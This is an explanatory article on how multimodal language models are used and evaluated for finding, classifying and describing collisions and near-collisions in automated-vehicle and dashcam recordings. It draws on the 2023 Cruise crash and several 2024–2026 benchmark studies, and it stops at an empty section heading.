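# Using multimodal language models to analyse safety events in automated vehicles and robots

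## Safety events, the records they leave and the work of analysing them

Automated vehicles and robots carry cameras and sensors that keep recording during a safety event, which is a collision, a near-collision or another dangerous failure of the machine. So far, crash investigators, engineers and trained coders have used the recordings to work out what happened. Researchers are now trying to use multimodal models for parts of this work. These are language models that take images, video or sensor readings as well as text and answer in text. How much people can trust the answers depends a good deal on which part of the work the model is doing.

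A collision is physical contact between a vehicle or robot and a person, another vehicle or an object. In a near-collision, only an emergency manoeuvre such as hard braking prevented a collision. Near-collisions are harder to identify because there is no impact to measure or damage to inspect, and two people watching the same clip can disagree about whether the braking was an emergency manoeuvre. Everything else is ordinary driving, which researchers sample as a baseline.

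Nearly all recorded driving is ordinary. SHRP 2, a large US study of everyday driving by people in their own cars, collected more than 1 million hours of video over some 35 million miles, according to *Overview*, a summary of the project. To find events in the study's 5,512,900 trip files, researchers ran a dozen trigger algorithms, which flag moments such as a sharp deceleration, then checked the results by hand. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or roughly one event for every 1,300 trips.

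### What an event leaves behind

Most events involving an automated vehicle leave camera video, telemetry, software logs and at least one written report. The video usually comes from the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose cameras and sensors recorded the event. Telemetry is the vehicle's stream of measurements, such as speed, acceleration and rotation.

Software logs are unique to automated systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without human supervision in the conditions it is built for. It turns sensor data into decisions in stages, and the vehicle stores the intermediate results: the objects detected, their classifications, their predicted movements and the manoeuvre chosen. The last type of record is the crash narrative, the free-text description in a police or company report. In the United States, a federal order requires companies to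 file crash reports.

Each of these records has limits. Video shows only what was in the camera's view. Telemetry records a jolt but doesn't identify what the vehicle hit. The logs contain the system's own interpretation of the scene, including its mistakes, and the company that runs the vehicle normally controls access to the logs. A narrative is limited by what its writer knows and how candid they are.

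### Five jobs under one name

People use the word "analysis" for at least five jobs. Finding means picking the few events out of hours of ordinary driving. Coding means sorting each event into fixed categories, such as rear-end or sideswipe, so that someone can count them. Reconstruction means establishing where each party was, how fast it was moving and in what order things happened. Explaining the cause means saying why the event happened as it did and what would have changed it. Assigning fault means judging who broke a rule or failed in a duty.

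A mistake generally does more harm the further down this list it occurs. When a search tool flags a harmless clip, a reviewer loses a minute. A missed event is worse, since nobody looks at the clip again, but one miss among hundreds seldom changes a conclusion. A miscoded crash shifts one count in a table. A wrong reconstruction has wider effects, because everyone who reasons about the crash afterwards starts from false facts. Engineers who accept a wrong cause will repair the wrong component and send the whole fleet back out with the defect still in it. An error about fault can expose a particular person or company to prosecution, an insurance claim or the loss of a permit.

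A claim about cause is also harder to check than a claim about what happened. Anyone can replay a clip to see whether two vehicles touched, but no recording shows why they did, because that depends partly on what would have happened otherwise.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

One well-documented crash required nearly all of this work. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit and ran over her. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

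The published technical review, a root cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, is part of a filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities regulator. The filing also contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials. Exponent's engineers needed different records for different questions. They worked through nine synchronised camera views and stepped through the software logs frame by frame. They also had the wheel and brake data, the maintenance history, the police report and the company's own report to the federal regulator.

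| Question | Record that settled it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the pedestrian first? | Camera video | The Nissan driver, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did |
| Had the Cruise car detected her? | Software logs | Yes, from 38.3 seconds before it hit her, but only intermittently after the Nissan's impact |
| When did a wheel run over her? | Anti-lock braking data | 0.23 seconds after the Cruise car's first contact |
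| Why did the car move off again? | Software logs and map data | The ADS registered a side impact, and the map mislabelled the edge of the lane |
| Was she visible during the dragging? | Left wide-angle camera | Yes, her feet and lower legs were in view throughout |
| Why did it stop after 20 feet? | Wheel-speed data | The left rear wheel turned out of step with the others, which triggered a stop |
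| Had a component failed? | Maintenance records and system data | Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault |

The root cause of the dragging was that the car classified a frontal impact as a side impact. When the car's collision detector senses contact, it uses the positions of tracked objects a moment earlier to infer which side of the car was hit. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors (laser rangefinders) that feed the detector picked up only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of the map error the system did not recognise its position as an acceptable place to stop.

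This account required both the video and the logs. The video shows the car driving on but not why, and the logs record a side collision that did not happen.

Exponent and Koopman (2024) disagree about the cause of the first contact between the Cruise car and the woman. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* is harsher, and uses Exponent's own figures to argue that the car would have avoided her entirely if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before contact. While she was still walking across its lane, the car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time.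 Koopman also objects that Exponent sometimes judges the car by what a machine could have done and sometimes by what a person could have done.

Braking at 0.78 seconds would have required an almost instant reaction to her landing, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems. But the Nissan struck her two seconds before that, in full view of the car's cameras. Exponent doubted that reacting then would have helped, which is hard to reconcile with its own stopping calculation.

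San Francisco police found the Nissan driver "most at fault" and cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations, but who was at fault has no bearing on why the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

The aftermath shows that an incomplete record can mislead people even when they read it correctly. Within minutes of the crash, staff had a 14-second video that ended before the car moved off again. They correctly saw that the Nissan had hit the woman first, but they also drafted a statement for reporters that wrongly said the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". An engineer worked out from other vehicle data at 3:45 a.m. that the car had dragged her, and staff received a 45-second video from all nine cameras at 6:28. The law firm's report in the Cruise filing documents that the communications team kept giving out the false statement that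 day. The company's first two written reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging.

A Cruise vice-president who showed the full video to an adviser to the mayor later said she had not noticed the dragging, which appears in one of the video's nine panes. Exponent also made an error in its executive summary, which has the Nissan's brake lights coming on 0.1 seconds after the car struck the woman. According to the body of the report, they came on 0.1 seconds after she came off the car, about 1.8 seconds after the strike.

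### Why people want to automate the work

Exponent delivered its analysis ten weeks after the crash, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Nobody can investigate every event this thoroughly. Even coding events, which takes far less work, has begun to exceed what the people who do it can handle.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, compared the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The researchers then read the narratives and excluded 239 incidents because the vehicle was off the public road, the automation was not engaged, or the event was not a crash (in one example, the arm of a parking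 gate came down on the car). They excluded two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

For each incident, the three researchers coded the type of crash, whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They needed the last judgement because companies had to report scrapes that human drivers never report to anyone. They accepted any answer that two of the three agreed on, and all three discussed the rest. They marked 80 incidents as police-reportable and 79 as "maybe", together 22% of the sample. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS press release on the study, lists 89 of those 159 incidents as involving Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

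Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the comparison with human drivers covers Waymo alone. Its vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate depends heavily on how the crashes were coded. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases, which the researchers counted to be conservative. With only the 25 firm cases, the rate would fall to about 0.5.

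Teoh and colleagues acknowledge how subjective this coding is. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, some were redacted entirely, and a phrase like "sustained minor damage" can describe a wide range of damage. As a rough check, they looked for signs of police involvement elsewhere in the federal data and found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. The codes evidently reflect real differences between crashes, but the researchers call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. A second team that coded the same federal data up to June 2025, six months later, had nearly 50% more incidents to read. A model that could read the narratives, or preferably analyse the video, would remove this bottleneck, provided that its errors were known and small enough.

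### How a multimodal model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. To handle images, it needs them in the same form. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, typically one for each small square of the image. Another component translates those lists into the numerical space that the model uses for words. The image and the user's question then form one sequence of tokens.

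Like any language model, the model then computes how probable each possible next token is given the sequence so far, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. Video input usually relies on frame sampling, in which the model receives a few still images instead of every frame. The Cruise car's first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds, so at one image per second the model would most likely receive no image of it.

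Both the image tokens and what the model learned from text during training influence which words it produces. When a figure is small, dark or visible for only a moment, patterns learned from text can outweigh the image. For example, "the car" is a likely continuation of "the pedestrian stepped in front of", whatever the images show. That sentence would have been false in the Cruise crash, but it would have read just as well as a true one. The model produces grammar, a confident tone and plausible detail through the same word-by-word prediction whether or not the images support the result, so fluent text is not evidence of accuracy.

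### Counting the errors

A hallucination is a statement by a model that its evidence does not support, such as a mention of a vehicle that was not there. An omission is a relevant event missing from an otherwise plausible account. For example, "The car braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped" invents nothing about the Cruise crash, but it leaves out the most important thing the car did, which was to move again and drag the pedestrian.

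Three figures describe how often a model makes mistakes when finding events. Suppose a model processes 1,000 clips, of which 20 contain a collision and 980 show ordinary driving. It reports a collision in 46 clips, of which 16 contain one and 30 do not.

- Recall is the share of real events that the model reports: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of its reported events that are real: 16 of 46, or about 35%.
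- The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary clips that it reports as events: 30 of 980, or about 3%.

The percentage of correct answers is almost useless here, because this model is right on 966 of 1,000 clips and a model that never reported anything would be right on 980.

Precision also depends on how rare events are in the recordings, so a figure from one test does not apply to another setting. If the same model, with the same recall and false alarm rate, searched recordings in which one trip in 1,300 contains an event, as in SHRP 2, its precision would fall to about 2%. A reviewer would then have to check about fifty reports for each real event, which may still be much less work than watching every recording.

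For all three figures, a tester compares the model's answer for each clip with a reference answer, which people usually supply. The 79 "maybe" codes in the IIHS study suggest that these reference answers can be uncertain. The figures also do not measure the quality of the model's account. A model that reports a collision in the right clip gets full credit even if it also describes a truck that does not appear in the clip.

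## How a model turns driving video into an account of an event

Researchers usually analyse driving video with a pipeline, a program that picks which images to send to a multimodal model, asks it a series of narrow questions and combines the answers into one account. They seldom give the model the whole video and just ask what happened. The pipeline's design can matter as much as the choice of model. In a 2026 competition, one team raised a single model's score from 0.42 to 0.55, mostly by changing the images and questions it was given.

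### A pipeline from 2024

*Using Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) for Automated Detection* (Abu Tami, Ashqar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline for dashboard-camera video. The pipeline ran on Google's Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so its scores are out of date. Later systems still use most of its parts, several of which the study tested separately.

The pipeline first chooses frames. It takes one image per second and groups neighbouring images with a sliding window:

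Window(tᵢ) = {Frame(tᵢ), Frame(tᵢ₊₁), …, Frame(tᵢ₊ₙ₋₁)}

Here tᵢ is the time of the first image and n is the number of images in the window. With n = 2, the model receives images 1 and 2 together, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. Because the windows overlap, the model can compare every image with the one after it.

The pipeline next prompts the model to answer yes or no to whether the scene contains a hazard. It prompts for details only if the answer is yes. The "What" question covers the kind of hazard, such as a pedestrian, a vehicle or part of the road infrastructure. "Which" covers identifying features, such as a pedestrian's appearance or a car's make. "Where" covers the hazard's position, its distance from the ego vehicle and its direction of movement. The model also recommends an action to the driver, because the pipeline is intended for in-car warnings as well as later analysis.

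For several of these questions, the model must pick from a short list of answers. The researchers meant this to limit hallucination, and it does keep the model from naming things outside the list. But the model can still choose wrongly, and if a hazard such as a deer isn't on the list, none of the answers is correct. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the first question, the pipeline never asks the rest, so the finished account cannot have better recall than the first answer.

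### Worked examples and repeated answers

Abu Tami and colleagues tried three ways of getting an answer from the model, which they write as MLLM. In the zero-shot version, the model receives only the question and the images:

Prediction = MLLM(Prompt, Frames)

The few-shot version adds clips that people have already labelled:

Prediction = MLLM(Prompt, Examples, Frames)

Few-shot prompting involves no training. The examples sit earlier in the same sequence of tokens and change which answer is most probable next.

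The third method is voting. The pipeline puts the same question N times, with slightly different settings so that the answers can vary, and keeps the most frequent:

Prediction = Top-k({MLLM(Prompt, Frames)} repeated N times)

With k = 1, this is an ordinary vote in which the commonest answer wins.

The team tested the methods on 300 two- to five-second clips from DRAMA, a collection of driving videos that people have labelled for risk. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

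| Method | Hazard or not | Type of road | Car's direction | Source of hazard | Advised action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, zero-shot | 68 | 64 | 87 | 56 | 37 | 62.4 |
| Four images, zero-shot | 47 | 72 | 86 | 44 | 35 | 56.8 |
| Ten worked examples | 79 | 81 | 90 | 64 | 44 | 71.6 |
| Vote over five answers | 71 | 67 | 89 | 55 | 39 | 64.2 |
| Least that a fixed guess could score | 50 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 13 | 31 |

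The last row is calculated from the number of possible answers. If a question has two possible answers, the more common one must be right for at least half of the clips, so always giving that answer would score at least 50%. The actual score is higher when the answers are not evenly split. The article charts how often each answer occurs, but the researchers do not compare their scores with this baseline.

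With four images, the model did worse on the hazard question than it would have by always giving the more common answer. It scored between 86% and 90% on the car's direction in all the zero-shot, few-shot and voting runs, but always answering "straight" might have done nearly as well, because most cars drive straight ahead most of the time.

With more images, the score for the type of road rose from 64% to 72%, while the score for the hazard question fell by 21 points. The researchers suggest a trade-off between added context and the model's ability to generalise, but they did not test this explanation against others.

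Ten examples helped most on road type and the hazard question, perhaps because they showed the model how the human labellers used their categories. A written description of the labelling scheme did not have the same effect, and the average with it was only 59.8%.

Voting over repeated answers did little to improve accuracy. On the hazard question, single answers were right 68% of the time and a vote over five answers was right 71% of the time. The vote would have been right about 81% of the time if the model's errors had been independent from one attempt to the next. The model evidently repeated the same mistakes on the same clips, which a vote cannot correct. With nine answers, average accuracy returned to 62.4%, the same as with one.

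### The headline figures

Abu Tami and colleagues state in their abstract that the highest overall accuracy was "about 79%", but in their results table 79% is the score for the hazard question alone, with ten examples. The overall figure is 71.6%, and their conclusion gives it as about 67%. They also compare the 79% with the scores of three other systems, but those systems answered different questions about different datasets, so the comparison cannot show which system is best.

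An average over five questions also overstates how often the whole account is correct. The model chose the right action for only 44% of the clips, so it answered all five questions correctly for at most 44%. If its errors were independent across questions, that share would be about 16%.

The hazard question measures how well a model agrees with the labellers about which scenes call for caution, not how well it finds safety events. *DriveSafe* (2026), which analyses the same DRAMA collection, reports that the five most common risk keywords are traffic congestion, a stopped vehicle, a red light, slowing and a vehicle in front, which mostly describe ordinary traffic. A model that scores 79% on this question could have a much higher or lower recall for collisions.

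An earlier preprint, *Using Multimodal Large Language Models for Automated Detection* (Abu Tami, Ashqar and Elhenawy, 2024), reported a better result on much less evidence. Gemini averaged 81.6% over six questions. The individual scores in the results tables are all multiples of five, as they would be if the test used 20 clips worth five points each. Gemini scored 60% on the hazard question, which would be 12 of 20 clips. With so few clips, its true accuracy could be anywhere between roughly 40% and 80%.

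In the preprint, voting across answers to different versions of the images reduced accuracy. Accuracy was 81.6% with the original images, 43.3% when they were rotated by 30 degrees and about 25% when visual noise was added. The vote scored 51.6%, because answers to the altered images could outvote the answer to the original. In another test, accuracy fell to 71.6% when the researchers replaced earlier images with the model's own summary, which could preserve only what the model had noticed.

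In *Enhancing Traffic Safety with a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Abu Tami (2025) later fine-tuned a much smaller model on more than 7,000 questions and answers based on DRAMA. Those questions use the same broad idea of risk.

### How often an image catches the impact

Suppose two vehicles are in contact for d seconds, and a pipeline takes r images per second from a random starting point. The probability that at least one image shows the contact is r × d, up to a maximum of 1.

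If a contact lasts 0.15 seconds, the probability that at least one image shows it is 0.15 at one image per second and 0.45 at three. The 2024 pipeline uses one image per second, so it would have no image of 17 out of 20 such contacts. Guaranteeing an image of the contact requires about 6.7 images per second, or 200 for a 30-second clip. The Cruise car's first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds, so guaranteeing an image of it would require 20 images per second.

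These durations are realistic. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (Saha, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accident is visible for roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds of a 30-second clip, and that even sampling four images per second often missed the moment of contact.

A model can sometimes infer a collision from its aftermath, such as a damaged car or a person lying in the road, without an image of the collision itself. A near-collision leaves no such traces, and the main evidence of one is a sudden change of speed or direction. Detecting that change requires at least two images and the time between them. A car braking hard from 30 mph stops in under two seconds, so sampling one image per second would capture the braking in only one or two images.

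Each additional image adds many tokens to the sequence, and extra images made Gemini 1.5 less accurate on the DRAMA clips. Later designers have mostly tried to make better use of the images they send.

### Cutting the video into pieces

SeeUnsafe, a pipeline that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Language and Vision Meet Road Safety*, cuts the video into short pieces and has the model classify each one as normal (0), a near-collision (1) or a collision (2). The whole video then takes the most severe label:

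Class of video = max(class of piece 1, …, class of piece K)

A majority vote would be a poor choice here, because a collision may occupy only one piece out of many and the ordinary pieces would decide the result. But taking the maximum makes false alarms accumulate. If the model wrongly flags a fraction f of ordinary pieces, independently of one another, it flags 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ of ordinary videos of K pieces. With f at 10%, it flags 27% of ordinary three-piece videos. An hour of video contains 360 ten-second pieces, so even a 1% error rate would flag about 97% of ordinary hours.

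SeeUnsafe also marks the images. One vision program finds the people and vehicles in the first image, and another tracks their outlines through the video and gives each a number. After classifying a video as a collision or near-collision, the model identifies the two road users involved by their numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested SeeUnsafe on 249 scenes from Toyota's Woven Traffic Safety dataset, which focuses on pedestrians and vehicles. The sample included 106 collisions, 39 near-collisions and 104 normal scenes, filmed mainly by overhead cameras, and the researchers picked the best view of each by hand. Always answering "collision" would have been right 42.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 71.5% when it received all nine images at once with a simple prompt and 76.3% when used within SeeUnsafe, a difference of 12 videos.

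The same pipeline lowered the score of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. It scored 58.2% with the simple prompt, 45.0% when the video was split into pieces, and 37.8% when the outlines were also added, which is below the fixed guess. The model often mistook normal scenes for near-collisions, and under the maximum rule one such mistake can determine the result for the whole video.

GPT-4o's overall score also obscures how poorly it recognised near-collisions. It recognised more than 90% of the daytime collisions, but only about 10% of the daytime near-collisions and two of the 13 night-time ones. The collision videos last 86 seconds on average, so the nine images from each are more than nine seconds apart, and the chance that one of them shows a 0.15-second contact is under 2%. GPT-4o must usually have relied on what came before and after the contact. In one illustrated collision, the car and the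 pedestrian are still touching in the final images, but a near-collision has no contact to show.

Identifying the road users involved was harder than classifying the video. GPT-4o identified both correctly in 70 of 136 videos, or 51.5%. In 48 of the 136, the tracking programs had already lost at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 87.5% on the other 88, but 70 out of 88 is 79.5%.

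GPT-4o also graded the written accounts from 0 to 100 against reference answers, because the usual measures count matching words and barely penalise serious errors. Replacing "pedestrian" with "cyclist" in a sample sentence still gave a score of at least 0.90 out of 1 on one such measure. Among collisions that SeeUnsafe classified correctly, the explanations averaged only 24, which the scoring instructions define as a poor match with many wrong or missing details. GPT-4o was grading its own work against references it had helped to draft, so the exact number deserves little weight, but correct labels still often came with poor explanations.

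### Finding the moment first

The ACCIDENT challenge of 2026 tested how well pipelines identify when a crash happens, where in the picture it is and what type it is. The five types are head-on, rear-end, sideswipe, T-bone (one vehicle hits the side of another) and single-vehicle. For *ACCIDENT*, Picek, Cermak and colleagues collected 2,027 real clips from fixed traffic cameras and made 2,211 synthetic ones in a driving simulator. Entrants had no labelled real clips for training.

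Every clip contains a crash, so the challenge does not measure recall or false alarms. Unlike a camera on an ego vehicle, the camera is stationary, and it is often far away. The supplement to *ACCIDENT* (2026) rates about two-thirds of the clips as poor or very poor in quality, and the marked crash area typically covers 0.7% of the picture.

Each answer earns between 0 and 1. Times and places earn partial credit that shrinks with distance from the reference answer, while the type is either right or wrong. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the averages for time (T), place (S) and type (C):

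Score = 3 / (1/T + 1/S + 1/C)

The harmonic mean stays close to the weakest of the three, and a zero on any one makes the total zero.

Tatematsu and Takahashi (2026), in *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding*, describe the winning entry. It makes three calls to Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model from 2025:

1. The model receives the whole clip at four images per second, up to 128 images, with the time printed on each. It gives a first estimate of time, place and type.
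2. It receives up to 12 images from within two seconds of that time, plus up to four from further away for context, and estimates the time again.
3. It receives a single image from the revised time and points to the impact.

The pipeline limits how far the second call can move the time, so one wildly wrong answer has little effect. It caps the difference between the two estimates at 1.5 seconds, then moves the first estimate toward the second by 35% of the capped difference. If the first estimate is 12.0 seconds and the second is 13.0, the result is 12.35. If the second is 20.0, the result is 12.525.

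Two other entries divide the work differently. Saha and colleagues use the same 32B model in two passes. For the second pass, they draw numbered boxes around the vehicles and supply the coordinates as text. *Metadata-Aware Multi-Prompt Reasoning for Zero-Shot Accident Understanding* (Singh, Pal and colleagues, 2026) first uses a separate program to find the images that best match the words "traffic accident". A smaller Qwen model then identifies the accident type by a vote over its answers to five different prompts, and an object detector finds the place.

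| System | Time | Place | Type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, an organisers' baseline | 0.343 | 0.488 | 0.293 | 0.358 |
| Best combination of organisers' baselines | 0.343 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Qwen 9B with five prompts | 0.369 | 0.350 | 0.506 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in two passes | 0.549 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Winning three-stage entry | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.599 | 0.567 |

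Human annotators averaged 0.979 for time, 0.995 for place and 0.923 for type when the organisers compared their labels with the consensus. That comparison somewhat overstates their accuracy if their own labels contributed to the consensus, but the gap between humans and models is still very large. The winning entry got the type of crash wrong in two out of five clips. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in the table.

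The baselines are also weaker than their scores make them appear. Singh and colleagues report that a rule that always picks the centre of the picture, a quarter of the way through the clip, scored about 0.32. Molmo-7B, which processed the video, scored only 0.358.

### Which changes helped

Tatematsu and Takahashi added their components one at a time and recorded the score on the public part of the test:

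| Component added | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all three answers | 0.422 | |
| Separate call for the place | 0.516 | 0.094 |
| Description of the road layout | 0.518 | 0.002 |
| Rule against T-bones where roads do not cross | 0.523 | 0.005 |
| Second estimate of the time | 0.532 | 0.010 |
| More and larger images in the first call | 0.552 | 0.020 |
| Small contribution from a 235B model | 0.554 | 0.002 |
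| Moving the point onto the nearest vehicle | 0.555 | 0.001 |

About 70% of the improvement came from asking the model for the place separately from the time. When it gave both together, its coordinates clustered on a coarse grid. The gain from each addition depends partly on the order in which they were made. The team tuned the system against this public score, but this does not seem to have inflated the result, since the final entry scored slightly higher, at 0.571, on the hidden part of the test.

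Several changes that seemed likely to help made the results worse. Raising the rate from four to ten images per second lowered the score by 0.009. Using larger images, or three images instead of one, made the model worse at pointing to the impact. The 235B model on its own did worse than the 32B model. Turning on "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, cut the time score from 0.42 to 0.06. That result applies to the Qwen model in this pipeline, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

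Voting added little here too. Asking the model three times changed fewer than about ten of the 2,027 predictions, and Singh and colleagues improved their score by only 0.005 by using five prompts instead of one. Their methods for finding the time and place added more, improving on simpler alternatives by 0.039 and 0.053 respectively.

Examining a moment of the video closely does not help if the first pass picked the wrong moment. Saha and colleagues found that when their model was uncertain, it tended to choose the middle of the clip. In sideswipes, it could choose an earlier moment when the vehicles passed close to each other. In single-vehicle crashes, it sometimes described a second vehicle that wasn't there and reported a T-bone collision.

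Processing time is another limit. The winning team's 32B model took about 13 hours to process the 2,027 clips on one graphics processor, about 23 seconds per clip. At that rate, a collection the size of SHRP 2 would take hundreds of thousands of processor-hours, so a faster method, such as searching the telemetry, has to pick out the candidates first.

A smaller video model can also search the clip for the accident. *SynCrash* (2026) describes one that slides a 16-frame window along the clip two frames at a time, estimates the probability of an accident at each position and picks the position with the highest probability. The model was trained on simulated crashes that had been blurred and degraded to resemble traffic-camera footage. Tatematsu and Takahashi had less success with simulated data, as learning from it improved their results in the simulator but worsened them on real video.

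## Adding vehicle sensor data and training on crashes

Even well-chosen images often cannot show whether two vehicles touched. A forward-facing camera does not capture a car that hits the ego vehicle from behind, and the bonnet can hide the last few centimetres before a frontal impact. An emergency stop just short of a bumper can look almost the same on video as a light knock against it. The two differ in the force on the vehicle, which an inertial measurement unit (IMU) records. This small sensor, often built into the dashcam, measures acceleration and rotation many times a second.

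Acceleration readings are ambiguous too. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo et al., 2026) provides sensor data from 31,090 crashes and about 158,000 other events in US commercial vehicles. Some of these other events, such as potholes and trailer dockings, can jolt a vehicle as sharply as a crash. Crashes are also harder to detect in the heaviest vehicles, because their mass dampens the jolt. Images can show whether a vehicle hit a pothole or a parked car, and acceleration readings can help distinguish a near-collision from a contact, so a model that receives both should identify more events correctly.

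### Matching the readings to the images

Trinci, Piñeiro Monteagudo and Taccari of Verizon Connect, a fleet-tracking company, tested combining vehicle sensor data with training on crashes in *Enhancing Multimodal Large Language Models for Safety-Critical Driving Video Analysis* (May 2026). Their dashcams record 30 images, 100 acceleration readings, 100 rotation readings and one GPS speed reading a second.

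The pipeline first searches a 16-second clip for the strongest acceleration or braking along the vehicle's direction of travel. It keeps the four seconds before that moment and the two seconds after, and takes three images per second, 18 in all. Each image therefore has to be matched with a third of a second of sensor data, or 33 readings. The pipeline averages the acceleration readings (a) and adds up the rotation readings (ω):

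Acceleration for one image = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₃₃) / 33

Rotation for one image = (ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ω₃₃) / 100

Each rotation reading is a turning rate that applies for a hundredth of a second, so the second formula gives the angle the vehicle turned. A steady turn of 30 degrees per second comes to 9.9 degrees per image. For speed, the pipeline interpolates linearly between consecutive GPS readings. It then adds all these numbers to the prompt as text, alongside the corresponding images.

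Averaging keeps the prompt short but understates the peak acceleration in an impact. Suppose a light collision slows the vehicle at 25 m/s² for a tenth of a second, with no acceleration for the rest of the interval. The average is 7.6 m/s², about the same as hard braking on a dry road. To tell the two apart, the model has to rely on the neighbouring values, since braking usually lasts for several images and an impact for only one or two. Trinci and colleagues suggest that a future version could have a separate encoder for the raw sensor data, like the vision encoder for images.

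### A large model writes the labels

Fine-tuning a model to describe crashes requires many good crash descriptions, and few exist. Trinci and colleagues used a large "teacher" model to generate descriptions, then trained a small "student" model on them.

The teacher was Claude Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic. It received the images, the aligned telemetry and the output of several specialist programs. One of these programs detects crashes from the sensor readings, and another classifies harsh manoeuvres from the readings and video together. Two more check for drivers running red lights or stop signs, and an object detector draws boxes around road users. The teacher used all this to write captions, questions and answers, producing more than 80,000 labels for 7,000 private US dashcam videos.

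The student was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model from 2025 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained fewer than 50 million new ones in small add-on components called adapters. They never gave the student the specialist programs' output, so it had to learn to produce the teacher's descriptions from images and telemetry. They also randomly withheld the telemetry from half of the training examples so that the student would still work with video alone.

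Clips from two public collections brought the dataset to 18,000 videos. Fine-tuning took about five hours on four graphics processors and cost less than $100, excluding the expense of collecting the videos and running the teacher model.

### What training and telemetry added

General models can miss even an obvious crash. Trinci and colleagues show a 16-second clip in which a collision is clearly visible, but Amazon Nova Pro, Gemini Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all described ordinary traffic at a junction.

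In the main test, each model classified clips as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without telemetry. The last two columns give recall when the model only had to separate collisions and near-collisions from normal driving, first on the company's own clips with telemetry and then on video from Nexar, a dashcam company.

| Model | Three classes, with telemetry | Three classes, video only | Recall, own clips | Recall, Nexar |
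|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 53.8 | 54.6 | 35.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.9 | 53.7 | 63.3 | 35.5 |
| Molmo 2 | 59.2 | 55.3 | 69.0 | 92.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 49.2 | 39.7 | 25.3 | 7.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 31.0 | 18.4 |
| QwenVL 3.5 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 63.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL before fine-tuning | 46.1 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL after fine-tuning | 87.7 | 74.5 | 87.3 | 63.1 |

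With telemetry, the general models scored between 46% and 59% on three classes, and the fine-tuned model scored 87.7%. The fine-tuned model had higher recall without flagging more ordinary clips. The published figures imply that its false alarm rate was about 7% on the company's own clips, compared with about 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training made more difference than telemetry. With video alone, training raised the Qwen model's score from 44.7% to 74.5%. Telemetry added only 1.4 points before fine-tuning but 13.2 points afterwards, so the model seems to have learned to interpret telemetry from its training examples. The effect of telemetry varied among the general models. Without telemetry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on the three-class task, but its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 56.7% when it only had to separate events from normal driving. Trinci and colleagues report that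 removing telemetry hurt every model on every task, but Nova Pro's three-class score rose slightly.

### The Nexar clips

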